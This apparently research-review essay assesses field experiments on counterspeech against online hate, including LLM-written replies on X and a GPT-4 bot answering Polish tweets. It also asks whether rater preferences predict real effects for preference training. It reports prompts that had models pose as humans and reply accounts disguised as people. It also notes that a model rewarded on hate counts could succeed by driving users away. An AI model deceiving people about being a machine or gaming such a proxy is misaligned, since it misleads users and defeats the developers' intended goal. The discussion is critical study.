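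People who follow each other might pass the effect on, so Jahani and colleagues grouped users who often mentioned one another into 4,253 clusters and assigned whole clusters to see the adverts or not. They then switched 18% of individuals at random to the other condition. This let them check whether people who were not shown the adverts changed when many of their contacts were, and they found no sign of that.

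Users assigned to see the adverts posted 2.5% less hate than the control group during the campaign (p = 0.032). X's advertising system showed the video to only 45.8% of them. If the campaign affected only people who were shown it, it reduced their hateful posts by about 5.5% (2.5% divided by 0.458). The percentages are approximate, because half of the users posted less than one hateful item a month and the calculation is less reliable with numbers that small.

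Total posting fell by 4.6%, more than hate did, although the difference isn't statistically significant. So the adverts didn't clearly make the average user's posts less hateful. They may have persuaded people to spend less time arguing on X, or people may have tired of the adverts, since those the campaign reached saw the video about 52 times on average. The control group saw no substitute advert, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effects of the celebrities or of irritation at the repetition.

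The campaign also had less effect on the people it would be most useful to change. Hate fell by 3.2% among users whose earlier posts contained a below-average share of it, and by a non-significant 1.9% among the rest. Again, the gap between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

Jahani and colleagues report that about 75% of the reduction persisted for four months after the adverts stopped. They estimated this from how far any change in a user's posting during the campaign carried over afterwards, not by comparing the treated and control groups in those months. Their equation doesn't include whether the user was treated, so someone who posted less because of a new job would count towards the 75% as much as someone moved by the video. The figure describes the campaign's effect only if changes caused by the campaign last as long as changes with other causes.

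Treated users already appeared to post slightly less hate than the control group in the two months before the campaign. Jahani and colleagues think these users deleted old posts after seeing the video, which fits the deletions in the Twitter experiments, but the groups may also have differed from the start.

Jahani and colleagues also looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the adverts, participants reposted its hateful posts 2.9% less. The researchers extend this to the whole range of exposure and estimate an average reduction of about 53%. Treated users cut their own hateful reposts by only 2.6%, so the larger figure is hard to explain unless X's ranking system responded strongly by showing those accounts to fewer people, as the researchers suspect.

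### Which findings repeat

| Experiment | People | Message | Effect on later hate | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | 242 | A rebuke from a white or Black man with few or many followers | Fell for a white sender with many followers; undetectable after two months | Slur use rose in one small subgroup |
| Siegel and Badaan | 957 | Appeals to Arab or religious identity, some endorsed by elites | Fell for the endorsed religious appeal only | Same message did best in a survey |
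| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 | Empathy, warning or humour from a neutral account | −0.10 SD for empathy, borderline | Deletion up 8.4 points; total posting down |
| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 | Perspective messages or disapproval from a neutral account | −0.08 SD for perspective messages, not significant | Deletion up 3.6 points; likes down |
| Jahani and colleagues | 73,136 | Repeated celebrity video adverts, not replies | −2.5% by assignment | Total posting down 4.6% |

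Of the effects measured, deletion has the best evidence of being stable. The empathy messages of 2021 closely resemble the 2021–22 reports of a friend's hurt, which raised deletion by 0.12 SD. Weighted by precision, the two results average about 0.16 SD, and the true figure plausibly lies between 0.06 and 0.25. However, the same core team ran both experiments on the same platform within about a year. People can also delete a tweet without changing their minds.

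Most of the estimates show a reduction in later hate, but they don't agree on its size. The two smallest experiments found the largest effects. This is common when researchers study small effects with small samples, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, and those tend to exaggerate the effect. The estimate for the adverts is much more precise, a reduction of a few per cent, but an advert that people see dozens of times may work quite differently from one personal rebuke.

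It is also unclear how much the sender matters. Munger found a clear effect only with both a shared race and a large following, and Siegel and Badaan only with both a shared religion and an endorsement. These similar results suggest that the sender may matter, but nobody has repeated either design, and Hangartner and colleagues and Gennaro and colleagues both increased deletions using accounts with no visible identity. The Nigerian celebrities had high status, but no version of the video used ordinary speakers for comparison.

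Total posting fell in two experiments, but Gennaro and colleagues found little evidence of this effect. If it is real, a model rewarded for reducing the *number* of hateful posts could succeed by driving people off the platform rather than persuading them, though some developers might be happy with that.

Differences in effect between wordings are the hardest thing to detect in these results and the most needed for training. Gennaro and colleagues had expected the report from a friend to work best, but asking people to recall an attack on themselves increased deletion slightly more, by 0.17 SD compared with 0.12 or 0.13 SD for the other two perspective messages. None of the three was significantly better than disapproval. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.05 SD would require more than 6,000 people for each message, and the study had about 360.

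The evidence from these experiments that a civil reply works better than no reply is much stronger than the evidence that one civil reply works better than another. A developer could still use the results to make training pairs, with a perspective message as the preferred reply and a humorous picture or a rebuke as the rejected one, and many of those labels might be right.

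## Machine-written replies tested on people who posted hate

People can write counterspeech tailored to each post, but they can't answer very many posts. The researchers who tested human-written messages therefore sent everyone the same few texts. A language model can write a new reply to every post, and Bär and colleagues tested whether such replies reduce hate.

### The replies and the people who got them

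Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, Bär and colleagues searched X for slurs and for broader words such as "muslim", "nazi" and "parasite". They recruited 2,778 people whose posts they judged hateful. They left out replies, retweets, likely bots and anyone who had posted fewer than five times in the past week. Their analysis omits 99 people whom X suspended or who changed their privacy settings, and 15 who withdrew after learning about the experiment.

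The paper counts a broad range of posts as hate. One says only "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI", and another calls the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. The tailored reply to the second post warns of "potential legal repercussions", which seem very unlikely, so the reply would fail a rule that allows warnings only when the danger is real.

People in the generic groups got one of five set messages, which the researchers say human experts wrote. For the tailored groups, Llama 3 70B wrote replies of two or three short sentences in a respectful tone. The researchers instructed it to explain why the post was harmful, then either show empathy for the people attacked or warn the poster about personal and professional consequences. They gave the model the post but no information about the person who wrote it.

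Researchers manually ran the accounts that posted the replies, which had unisex English names. To make the accounts look natural, they also reposted NASA and posted remarks such as "Just witnessed the most breathtaking sunset!" Recipients therefore had no way of knowing that a machine had written some of the replies. This deception is milder than the one on r/ChangeMyView, since none of the published replies includes a claimed personal history.

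An ethics board at LMU Munich approved the experiment. The researchers also argue that X users consent to public replies by accepting the platform's terms. Their acceptance may cover receiving a reply, but hardly taking part in an experiment. A better defence is that the researchers told people about the study afterwards and let them remove their data.

### What people did in the next two weeks

| Group | Deleted the hateful post | Later hateful posts per person | Change in toxicity |
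|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The generic warning did best on all three measures. Tailored empathy did worst on two of them, but people who got it posted less hate than those who got no reply.

These are raw averages. Bär and colleagues also adjusted for how people had behaved before the reply, which changes the results a lot. In the raw figures, toxicity rose by 6.75 percentage points more after tailored empathy than after generic empathy, but the adjusted gap is 2.80 points. Generic empathy and tailored warnings appear to increase later hate slightly in the table, but after adjustment, the estimates of later hate are lower for all four kinds of reply than for no reply.

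Five of the adjusted differences have a p-value below or close to 0.05:

| Comparison | Outcome | Adjusted difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning vs no reply | Hateful posts | −1.03 | 0.022 |
| Tailored warning vs generic warning | Hateful posts | +0.84 | 0.032 |
| Tailored empathy vs no reply | Deletion | −2.89 points | 0.035 |
| Tailored empathy vs generic empathy | Toxicity | +2.80 points | 0.048 |
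| Generic empathy vs no reply | Deletion | −2.62 points | 0.055 |

The generic warning reduced later hate by about 11%, though the p-value implies a plausible range of 2% to 21%. No kind of reply significantly changed toxicity compared with not replying.

When Bär and colleagues write that the tailored warning "increased" hateful posts, they mean compared with the generic warning. Compared with no reply, the two adjusted estimates together suggest that the tailored warning reduced hateful posts by about 0.2, which is close to zero. The only significant evidence that a machine-written reply did worse than no reply is the lower deletion rate after tailored empathy. Human-written generic empathy had nearly the same result, so machine authorship may not be the cause.

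Two of the outcomes are also hard to interpret. The researchers looked at no more than 100 posts per person, so for anyone who posted more than that in two weeks, the count of hateful posts is effectively a percentage and can miss the days just after the reply. The toxicity measure is a relative change, so a few rude remarks can double the score of someone whose posts were barely toxic before.

### The problem of 18 comparisons

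Bär and colleagues compared each of the four kinds of reply with no reply, and each tailored kind with its generic counterpart. With three outcomes, that makes 18 comparisons. If none of the replies had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. With 18 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.003, and the study's smallest p-value is 0.022. Four of the tests compare each reply with no reply on later hate. If only those count, the corrected p-value for the generic warning is 0.088, still above 0.05.

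The paper describes no correction for multiple tests. There doesn't seem to be a later version that adds one. MCML's *Research Group Stefan Feuerriegel*, a publication list with entries up to October 2026, still shows only the November 2024 preprint.

Bonferroni is strict, so these results don't show that the replies did nothing. Four of the 18 p-values fell below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. If the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more only about 1% of the time. But the tests share groups. Both significant results for hateful posts depend on the group that got the generic warning, so if those people happened to post less that fortnight, both results would appear together. Both empathy results for deletion also depend on the same control group.

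The researchers also checked whether the replies worked differently on people who pay for X Premium, which gives their posts more prominence. Empathy seemed to work worse on them. Subscribers who got tailored empathy posted more hate (p = 0.012) and were more toxic (p = 0.024), and generic empathy was also associated with higher toxicity (p = 0.049). But repeating the analysis this way adds up to 18 more tests, so these results are best treated as hypotheses for another experiment.

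The experiment gives weak evidence that generic warnings reduce hate and that tailored warnings are worse than generic ones. It gives no good evidence that tailoring helps. These results are still a problem for the assumption that a more relevant reply must work better, which the crowdworkers' ratings in the study by Cima and colleagues might suggest.

### Why this isn't a test of preference training

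The experiment can't show whether preference training produced replies that people like but that don't work. Every machine-written reply came from the chat version of Llama 3, which Meta trained partly on human preferences, and no group got replies from a version without that training. In a direct test, researchers would generate replies to hateful posts with the same model before and after preference training, and choose at random which reply to send.

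The experiment can't isolate the effect of machine authorship either, because a model wrote all the tailored replies and people wrote the generic ones. Separating the effects of authorship and tailoring would take two more groups, one getting tailored replies from people and the other getting generic replies from a model.

The generic and tailored warnings also differed in content. The generic ones mostly concern the reader's own future, and one ends by advising people to consider "the potential personal consequences of your post." The tailored ones also had to explain why the post was harmful. Llama 3's reply to an insult against Islam began with the risk that such speech could lead to violence against Muslims, then mentioned the poster's reputation, and ended by asking for respect for all religions. Most of that reply is a rebuke rather than a warning about personal consequences. If people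 who post hate dislike being rebuked, this could explain the difference in effect even if they never suspected that a machine wrote the reply.

A developer who accepted the result without question would mark generic warnings as preferred and tailored ones as rejected. DPO would then train the model to ignore the post it was answering. That might be right, but a p-value of 0.032 is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

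### Did recipients notice the machine?

Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, or resisted being corrected by a machine. They cite a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts, which found that people are more likely to recognise tailored messages as the work of a language model. They also cite research showing that people often react badly to empathy once they know it comes from a machine. Such a reaction would fit the poor results for tailored empathy, but nobody asked the recipients what they thought.

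Software can usually tell machine-written replies from human ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine language models imitate the replies of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained to spot the imitations was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers tried to make the text more human, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no more convincing than smaller models.

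A reply's toxicity was one of the most useful clues to whether a model had written it, presumably because the models were too polite. That makes the finding hard to apply to counterspeech, which is supposed to be polite. A civil reply from a charity volunteer might also look out of place on X.

Pagan and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than base models. Instruction training usually includes preference training, so training on judges' preferences may be partly why replies sound artificial. But instruction training also includes imitating example answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

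People are worse than classifiers at recognizing machine-written text. Pagan and colleagues say readers routinely miss the cues their software uses. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), researchers showed people a real Reddit conversation next to one written by Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o and asked which was human. They conclude that language models can generate realistic discussions. Llama 3 70B is from the same family and is the same size as the model that wrote the tailored replies, but a casual Reddit thread may be easier to fake than a short moralizing reply about stereotypes.

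The success of the generic warnings is another reason to doubt that sounding artificial explains the results. The warnings hardly sound like a spontaneous remark from a stranger, and anyone who looked through an account's other replies might have found the same text under someone else's post. If people ignore replies that seem automated, the warnings should have failed too. The explanation needs a further assumption, such as that people resent fake empathy or fake interest in their post more than an obviously generic message.

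If this explanation is right, developers could try to make replies sound more human. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compares tweets by GPT-4o with human ones and finds that the standard model's tweets are longer and more repetitive, with too many hashtags. Fine-tuning reduced almost all of these differences. Bär and colleagues had already limited the length and banned hashtags, so the remaining problem would be tone. But a developer who rules out deception couldn't use a reply that works only because recipients mistake the model for a person.

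### Why the result differs from the 2021 experiment

Bär and colleagues (2024) based their generic messages on those of Hangartner and colleagues (2021), but found that warnings worked best and empathy seemed to discourage deletion. The earlier study had found that empathy worked best and warnings had no consistent effect. Human-written empathy messages increased deletion by an estimated 8.4 percentage points in the 2021 study and reduced it by an estimated 2.6 points in the 2024 study. Judging by the reported p-values, a gap this large (11 points) would be very unlikely if the true effects were the same (p ≈ 0.002).

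One possible reason is that the platform X changed between the experiments. Bär and colleagues cite reports that it has become more hostile, and suggest that people who post hate now expect fewer repercussions. This could explain why counterspeech in general worked less well. It doesn't explain the order of the strategies well, because people who expect fewer repercussions should be less impressed by a warning. It also can't explain by itself why tailored replies did worse than generic ones, since both went out on X in the same weeks.

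The wording is a more promising explanation. The 2021 empathy messages named the group under attack, while the generic empathy messages of 2024 named nobody and contained lines such as "Together, we can build a kinder world." Gennaro and colleagues also named the group in their perspective messages, and deletions rose. Perhaps empathy works when it is about particular people but not when it is about kindness in general. The 2021 messages would then be partly tailored, so the comparison between "generic" and "tailored" replies is less clear-cut than it seems. The wording of the warnings also changed.

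Chance may still explain the missing benefits. Bär and colleagues think a lack of statistical power is unlikely because their sample was larger than those of several earlier experiments. But they divided it into five groups of about 530 people each. If a reply reduced hate by 0.10 SD, as empathy seemed to in 2021, a simple comparison of two such groups would detect it only about 37% of the time. Adjusting for earlier behaviour improves those odds, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

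A third possibility is that replies give hateful posts attention. A reply that engages with what someone wrote invites an answer, and the person may then want to win the argument and so have a reason to leave the post up. Bär and colleagues don't report how many people answered, but another experiment with machine-written replies measured this.

### A labelled bot in Poland

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, used GPT-4 to answer Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. Their account, "The Inclusive Guardian", had a profile that said it was a bot, but the prompt told GPT-4 that it was a Polish person in their twenties and not a language model. To keep the replies factual, the system gave GPT-4 the three most relevant of 23 articles that the researchers had checked.

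Between 24 August and 19 September 2023, the researchers posted 753 replies to hateful tweets and left 729 others unanswered for comparison. They tracked how other people reacted to the hateful tweets until six days after the experiment ended. They did not measure whether the people who posted the tweets posted less hate afterwards, so the experiment can't confirm or contradict the results from X in 2024.

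Their main outcome was new likes divided by new views. They reported it separately for original tweets and for tweets that were replies, and for two minimum view counts. The table shows averages per 1,000 views and excludes the bot's own replies.

| Hateful tweets | Likes without bot | Likes with bot | p-value | Replies without bot | Replies with bot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 views | 34.6 | 26.6 | 0.027 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 0.001 |
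| Original, at least 100 views | 36.5 | 33.7 | 0.279 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.123 |
| Reply, at least 10 views | 33.1 | 36.2 | 0.775 | 2.8 | 13.4 | <0.001 |
| Reply, at least 100 views | 37.9 | 31.9 | 0.148 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.140 |

Podolak and colleagues emphasise the first row, where likes per view fell by 23%. This is the only significant fall in likes among four, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The p-values for likes seem to come from one-sided tests, which count only a fall as evidence, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. The researchers also report a p-value of 0.003, but they calculated it by resampling only the unanswered tweets, which treats the average for the answered tweets as exact.

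The two groups weren't quite comparable either. Human reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 wrote. In 238 cases, the tweet wasn't hateful, and the reviewers removed such tweets from both groups. They rejected the other 168 replies for being spam-like, off topic, false or offensive. This removed those tweets from the treated group, but similar tweets stayed in the control group, which had no replies to reject. Many of the off-topic replies answered tweets with videos, images or links, which the model couldn't see. If such tweets attract more likes than plain text, the control group would have had a higher like rate even if the replies had no effect.

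The reviewers rejected about one in six of the replies to hateful tweets. One rejected reply defended Ukrainians by calling them "our workforce". A system that posted without review would have sent the rejected replies too, and the experiment doesn't show what effect they would have had.

The evidence that replies rose is stronger than the evidence that likes fell. In the two rows for tweets with at least 10 views, the results remain significant after correcting for all eight tests in the table. So the bot probably started conversations, which supports the idea that counterspeech draws attention to a post. The increase may still be very small, because many of the tweets had few views. If each had only ten, one extra reply for every ten tweets would produce the larger of the two increases. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of the extra replies came from the people who posted the tweets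 or from people already following the discussion. They didn't record whether the extra replies were hateful.

About half of the bot's replies linked to a source. Original tweets that got a link drew more replies than those that didn't, but links made no difference to likes. The model added links when it had a relevant article, so the tweet's topic may explain the extra replies.

Podolak and colleagues had also asked twelve people to judge replies from several older models, to help decide which model to use. GPT-3.5 did best, with its replies judged to be on topic 87% of the time and to be written by a bot only 23% of the time. The researchers then switched to GPT-4 when it came out because it scored better on general benchmarks. Developers usually choose models this way, but nothing in the process measured whether GPT-4 was better at reducing hate.

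### Other designs for field experiments

Two Reddit projects published in 2026 avoid some of these problems. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. The experiment involved 893 people. Because they were invited to talk to a chatbot, the chatbot's success couldn't depend on passing for human, and a conversation gave it more than one chance to persuade. But people who accept such an invitation are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore it, so a developer couldn't assume that a reply that worked in these conversations would also work on someone who hadn't agreed to talk.

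*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes a bot that answered insults with a message picked at random from 35 prewritten ones. The researchers then tracked how often each person insulted others. They kept the bot out of communities about sports, gaming, mental health and men's rights, partly because a pilot study had shown that members of some communities accept teasing.

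Picking messages at random is useful for training because the probability of sending each message is known, and the method by Lin and colleagues requires that probability to estimate how a new model would perform. With 35 messages, however, each one reaches only a small fraction of the people in the experiment. A developer would probably have to group the messages by strategy to learn anything, and would again be comparing kinds of reply rather than individual messages.

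The experiment closest to testing ratings against effects concerns propaganda, not hate. In *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues use several AI agents to rewrite prompts until the replies are as persuasive, emotionally engaging and shareable as possible. They then reply to randomly chosen pro-Russian posts on X and compare the likes, reposts and views of those posts with those of posts that get no reply. The experiment was still running when they described it. Two of the researchers also worked on the system by Kronfeld and colleagues, in which models impersonating pro-Russian users scored each draft.

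The experiment compares optimised replies with no reply, so it cannot show whether raising the replies' scores improved their effect. Even if the optimised replies clearly reduced the spread of propaganda, the first drafts might have done so just as well. Adding a third group that received the first drafts would test this.

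## How well ratings predict effects

None of the field experiments on hate compared highly rated replies with poorly rated ones, so the evidence on whether ratings predict effects is indirect. Some comes from studies of what raters like, and some from records of what follows different kinds of reply online. The most direct tests come from health and political campaigns, where researchers have asked people to judge messages and measured their effects.

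### What crowdworkers rewarded

Cima and colleagues collected ratings from 4,797 crowdworkers. 2,444 of them saw only a toxic comment and a reply, and the other 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the commenter. Each worker rated 14 replies from a pool of 140, which came from seven systems built on the same 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

The baseline system generated its reply from the toxic comment alone. Another system also used up to two earlier messages in the conversation, and a third used those messages plus ten of the commenter's past posts. For the other four systems, the researchers fine-tuned the model on existing counterspeech, sometimes adding ordinary Reddit conversations.

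Workers who saw no background rated replies from the system that used both the conversation and the commenter's history above the baseline's, both for adequacy and for their chance of persuading the commenter. Among workers who did see it, the clear gain in rated persuasiveness came from the system that used only the conversation.

This pattern is strange if workers were rewarding replies that fitted their context, because the workers who most clearly preferred replies based on a commenter's history couldn't see that history. They may have been responding partly to length, since these replies averaged 74 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the baseline's averaged 56.

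The four fine-tuned systems did worse than the baseline on every quality except seeming human. Cima and colleagues found that fine-tuning had removed a forum moderator's tone. The prompt gave the model the role of moderator, and without fine-tuning its replies always included an instruction to the commenter or an appeal to a norm. One such reply, to an attack on Christianity, begins "Hi there! I understand that you may have strong feelings about religion" and ends by proposing a welcoming and inclusive community. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on counterspeech and Reddit conversations and gave it the same background, 91% of its replies contained neither. Fine-tuned replies were also much shorter, averaging about 17 tokens.

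The workers gave their best ratings to replies that they also thought a machine had written. Their instructions may have encouraged this by defining counterspeech as a response that aims at respectful and constructive communication, which also fits a moderator's notice. Someone who has just insulted a stranger may not think as highly of such a notice from another user. The tailored replies that produced no clear drop in hate on X in 2024 had much the same tone.

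### How little one rating reveals

The workers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It averaged 0.004 across the questions. Two workers gave the same reply the same score 29% of the time, but most scores fell in the upper middle of the scale, so scores would often match by chance.

Averages over many workers can still be informative. Alpha is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from the people scoring them. If two separate crowds of $k$ people rated the same replies, the expected correlation between their average scores would be

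$$R_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

With an alpha of 0.004, a developer would need about 1,000 ratings of each reply for this correlation to reach 0.8. Cima and colleagues had about 480 per reply, which gives 0.66. Their comparisons between systems are more reliable, because each system's score averages over 20 replies.

On these figures, a single worker who scored two replies would put them in the same order as the whole crowd only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Asking workers to choose directly between the two replies would probably work better, because it wouldn't matter how generously each person uses a five-point scale. Bigger differences in quality also help. The 30 experts who compared FIRE with a fine-tuned Llama model chose FIRE's replies about nine times in ten.

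Low agreement only slightly weakens the argument that ratings are cheap. The workers earned $0.70 for rating 14 replies, or five cents each, so 1,000 ratings of one reply would cost about $50 in wages.

Preference training also requires raters to make a harder judgement than comparing different systems, which these workers did well. Across the seven systems, the use of commands such as "please refrain" had a rank correlation of 0.93 with average adequacy. Among replies from the same system, no feature of this kind had a correlation above 0.20. The two replies in a training pair usually come from the same model, so their tone may not differ as much as it did between these systems.

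### Automatic metrics disagreed with the raters

Developers often score replies with software instead, using measures such as how many words a reply shares with the post it answers. Cima and colleagues used seven indicators, including relevance, variety, readability and low toxicity, and combined them into one ranking of the systems. They then compared that ranking with the crowdworkers' rankings using Kendall's $\tau$:

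$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Seven systems make 21 pairs, so it's possible to work out how many pairs each pair of rankings agreed on.

| Rankings compared | $\tau$ | Pairs ranked the same way, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with background and workers without | 0.62 | 17 |
| Word-overlap metrics and workers without background | −0.05 | 10 |
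| Word-overlap metrics and workers with background | −0.43 | 6 |
| BERTScore metrics and workers with background | −0.71 | 3 |

BERTScore ranked the systems here in nearly the reverse of the workers' order, although it should improve on counting shared words because it uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts.

The design of the indicators explains some of the disagreement between automatic scores and ratings. One indicator scored a system higher the more its replies differed from the baseline's, but the workers liked the baseline. Another gave higher scores for short words and sentences, which favoured the terse fine-tuned replies. Seven systems are too few to show that metrics and raters generally disagree, but they do show that a developer can't assume a good automatic score means a good rating, let alone a good effect.

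### The field experiment on X made a different comparison

The study of crowdworkers' ratings and the study on X, where generic warnings did better than tailored ones, differ in too many ways to show together that people give high ratings to replies that don't work.

| | Cima and colleagues | Bär and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
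| Platform | Political forums on Reddit | X |
| Posts | Toxic comments, mostly obscene or insulting | Hateful posts |
| Contextualised reply | Used the conversation, the commenter's history or both | Used only the hateful post |
| Generic reply | Written by a model for that comment | One of a few stock messages |
| Outcome | Strangers' ratings | What the recipient did in the next two weeks |

The rows on contextualised and generic replies matter most. Bär and colleagues call a reply that a model wrote from the post alone "contextualised", but Cima and colleagues use the same kind of reply as their "generic" baseline. The crowdworkers did not rate stock warnings, and nobody on X got a reply based on their history, so both results could be right. Raters might even prefer the stock warnings, though I doubt it.

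A proper test would randomly assign the 140 rated replies, or new ones like them, to people whose posts they fit.

### Traits that raters like and the hate that follows

Another approach is to check whether replies with the traits that raters reward tend to be followed by less hate. If they are, ratings could be useful even though nobody has tested them directly.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, the study of German Twitter in which plain opinions did best, offers the most detail. The researchers looked for cases where one person tweeted, another replied and the first tweeted again. They matched similar cases and compared the first person's next tweet after different kinds of reply. They also followed 3,569 long discussions from tweet to tweet, and German Twitter as a whole over 1,461 days.

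A plain opinion can be quite blunt. In one of the study's examples, the writer addresses a television presenter by name and expresses disappointment in how she led a discussion, rather than shouting "Lying media!" Plain opinions were followed by less hate and less toxicity in all three analyses. But the rubric by Damo and colleagues gives the lowest mark for evidence to a reply with no supporting information.

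Replies that did contain evidence had mixed results. The researchers grouped facts, honest questions and exposed contradictions as "constructive comments". The tweets that followed these comments were less toxic but more extreme. The researchers suggest that evidence against a strongly held belief can provoke a backlash. But their measure counts a tweet as extreme if its language resembles that of either of two organised groups, one of which existed to oppose hate. Some of the "extreme" tweets may therefore have come from people joining in to support the constructive comment.

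Warmth in a reply did not reliably predict a good effect either. Crowdworkers in the study by Cima and colleagues found replies most persuasive when their main emotion was trust or anticipation. On German Twitter, hope, enthusiasm, joy and pride were associated with slightly less toxicity in the recipient's next tweet, but with worse discussions overall. The researchers think people often express these emotions to rally their own side, which a polite chatbot wouldn't be doing.

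More hate also tended to follow tweets that mentioned social groups, even when they spoke of both sides inclusively. That seems to conflict with the Twitter experiments, in which empathy messages named the group under attack and deletions rose. The experiments deserve more weight here because they assigned messages at random, whereas people on German Twitter may have mentioned groups mostly in arguments that were already about those groups. Empathy for the victims of hate was too rare in the German data for the researchers to judge it.

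Ratings and behaviour agree most closely about hostility. The crowdworkers found angry replies less persuasive than others, and on German Twitter anger was mostly followed by more hate. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues examined hostility more closely in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024, revised 2026). They studied people who used hate speech in their first post on one of 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. They matched these newcomers in 16,513 groups of three, in which one person had received counterspeech, one some other reply and one no reply. They matched people on 13 characteristics, including what the post said, how busy the thread was and how active the person had been elsewhere on Reddit.

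Counterspeech lowered the chance that a newcomer would post in another thread on the forum by an estimated 2.0% (p = 0.001), while hateful replies raised it by 3.1%. A language model sorted the replies, and about one in five of those it labelled counterspeech weren't, so the real effect of counterspeech may be somewhat larger. Hickey and colleagues can't tell whether the people who stopped posting had changed their minds, gone quiet or moved to another site.

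On average, this counterspeech was 88% more toxic than replies in the same forums that were neither hateful nor counterspeech. An earlier version of the research, publicised in 2024, presented hostile counterspeech as a way to drive people out of hate forums. The 2026 version doesn't support that. Its main analysis found no sign that toxicity changed the effect of counterspeech. When Hickey and colleagues looked only at civil counterspeech, they still found a reduction of 2.0%. For highly toxic counterspeech, they estimated an increase of 12.7%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.13). There is good evidence that civil replies discouraged newcomers, but no good evidence on whether hostile replies discouraged or encouraged them.

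Within the thread, more toxic replies were more likely to get toxic answers. Civil counterspeech also got more toxic answers than other equally civil replies. So the same kind of reply both provoked people in the thread and made newcomers less likely to return to the forum. A rater could correctly guess the next comment and still misjudge the reply.

A rater who marks down insults is therefore probably steering a model in a good direction. But chat models rarely insult anyone when asked for counterspeech. In the study by Cima and colleagues, none of the replies from the three systems without fine-tuning counted as toxic. A developer choosing between two civil replies needs to know about evidence, warmth and tone, and ratings match behaviour much less closely for those qualities.

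### Picking the more persuasive of two messages

Health campaigners face a similar problem when they have several anti-smoking adverts and money to broadcast only one. They may show the adverts to people, ask which seem most persuasive and broadcast the one rated highest. Researchers call these ratings perceived message effectiveness, and they call the adverts' measured influence on attitudes, intentions or behaviour actual message effectiveness.

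In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The message with the better ratings was also the more effective one in 58% of them. The difference from the 50% expected by chance fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the ratings came from the messages' intended audience, who should find it easier to judge which message works better than a crowdworker who has to imagine someone who posts hate.

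The 58% may understate how accurate the ratings were, because the measured effects contain errors too. If the better message in each pair is truly ahead by 0.1 SD and 100 people see each message, chance alone would put the worse message ahead in about 24% of studies. Perfect ratings would then appear right only 76% of the time, and ratings that were really right 65% of the time would appear right 58% of the time.

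For his other summary, O'Keefe ranked the messages in each of 35 studies by rating and by effect, and the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05. This result is harder to attribute to measurement error, which pulls a correlation towards zero but wouldn't normally eliminate it. The two summaries probably differ because a study with many messages supplies many pairs. A few such studies in which ratings predicted effects well could raise the share of correct pairs without much changing the average across studies.

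Accuracy of 58% might be enough for training, since the reward model for Facebook adverts was right about as often and still helped. But that model's mistakes were probably mostly random, while raters who share a taste for a moderator's tone repeat the same mistake.

### Why the tobacco evidence looks better

Seth Noar and colleagues, who work on tobacco education, defended ratings by replying to O'Keefe that the studies he had reviewed used very different measures and designs. They also pooled six studies that followed people over time, and found that people who rated anti-smoking messages as more effective were later more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and to take steps towards quitting (0.20). In an earlier analysis of 40 sets of results on various topics, Dillard, Weber and Vail had found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness.

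These correlations are real, but they compare people, while a campaigner or a developer needs to compare messages. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that four smokers each see one advert:

| Smoker | Advert | Rating out of 10 | Fewer cigarettes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 9 | 8 |
| Ben | A | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | B | 8 | 9 |
| Dev | B | 4 | 5 |

The smokers who gave high ratings cut down much more than those who gave low ones, and the correlation between rating and reduction is 0.88. Advert A has the higher average rating, 7 against 6, but advert B led to the larger average reduction, 7 cigarettes against 6. Someone who trusted the ratings because of the correlation would therefore broadcast the less effective advert.

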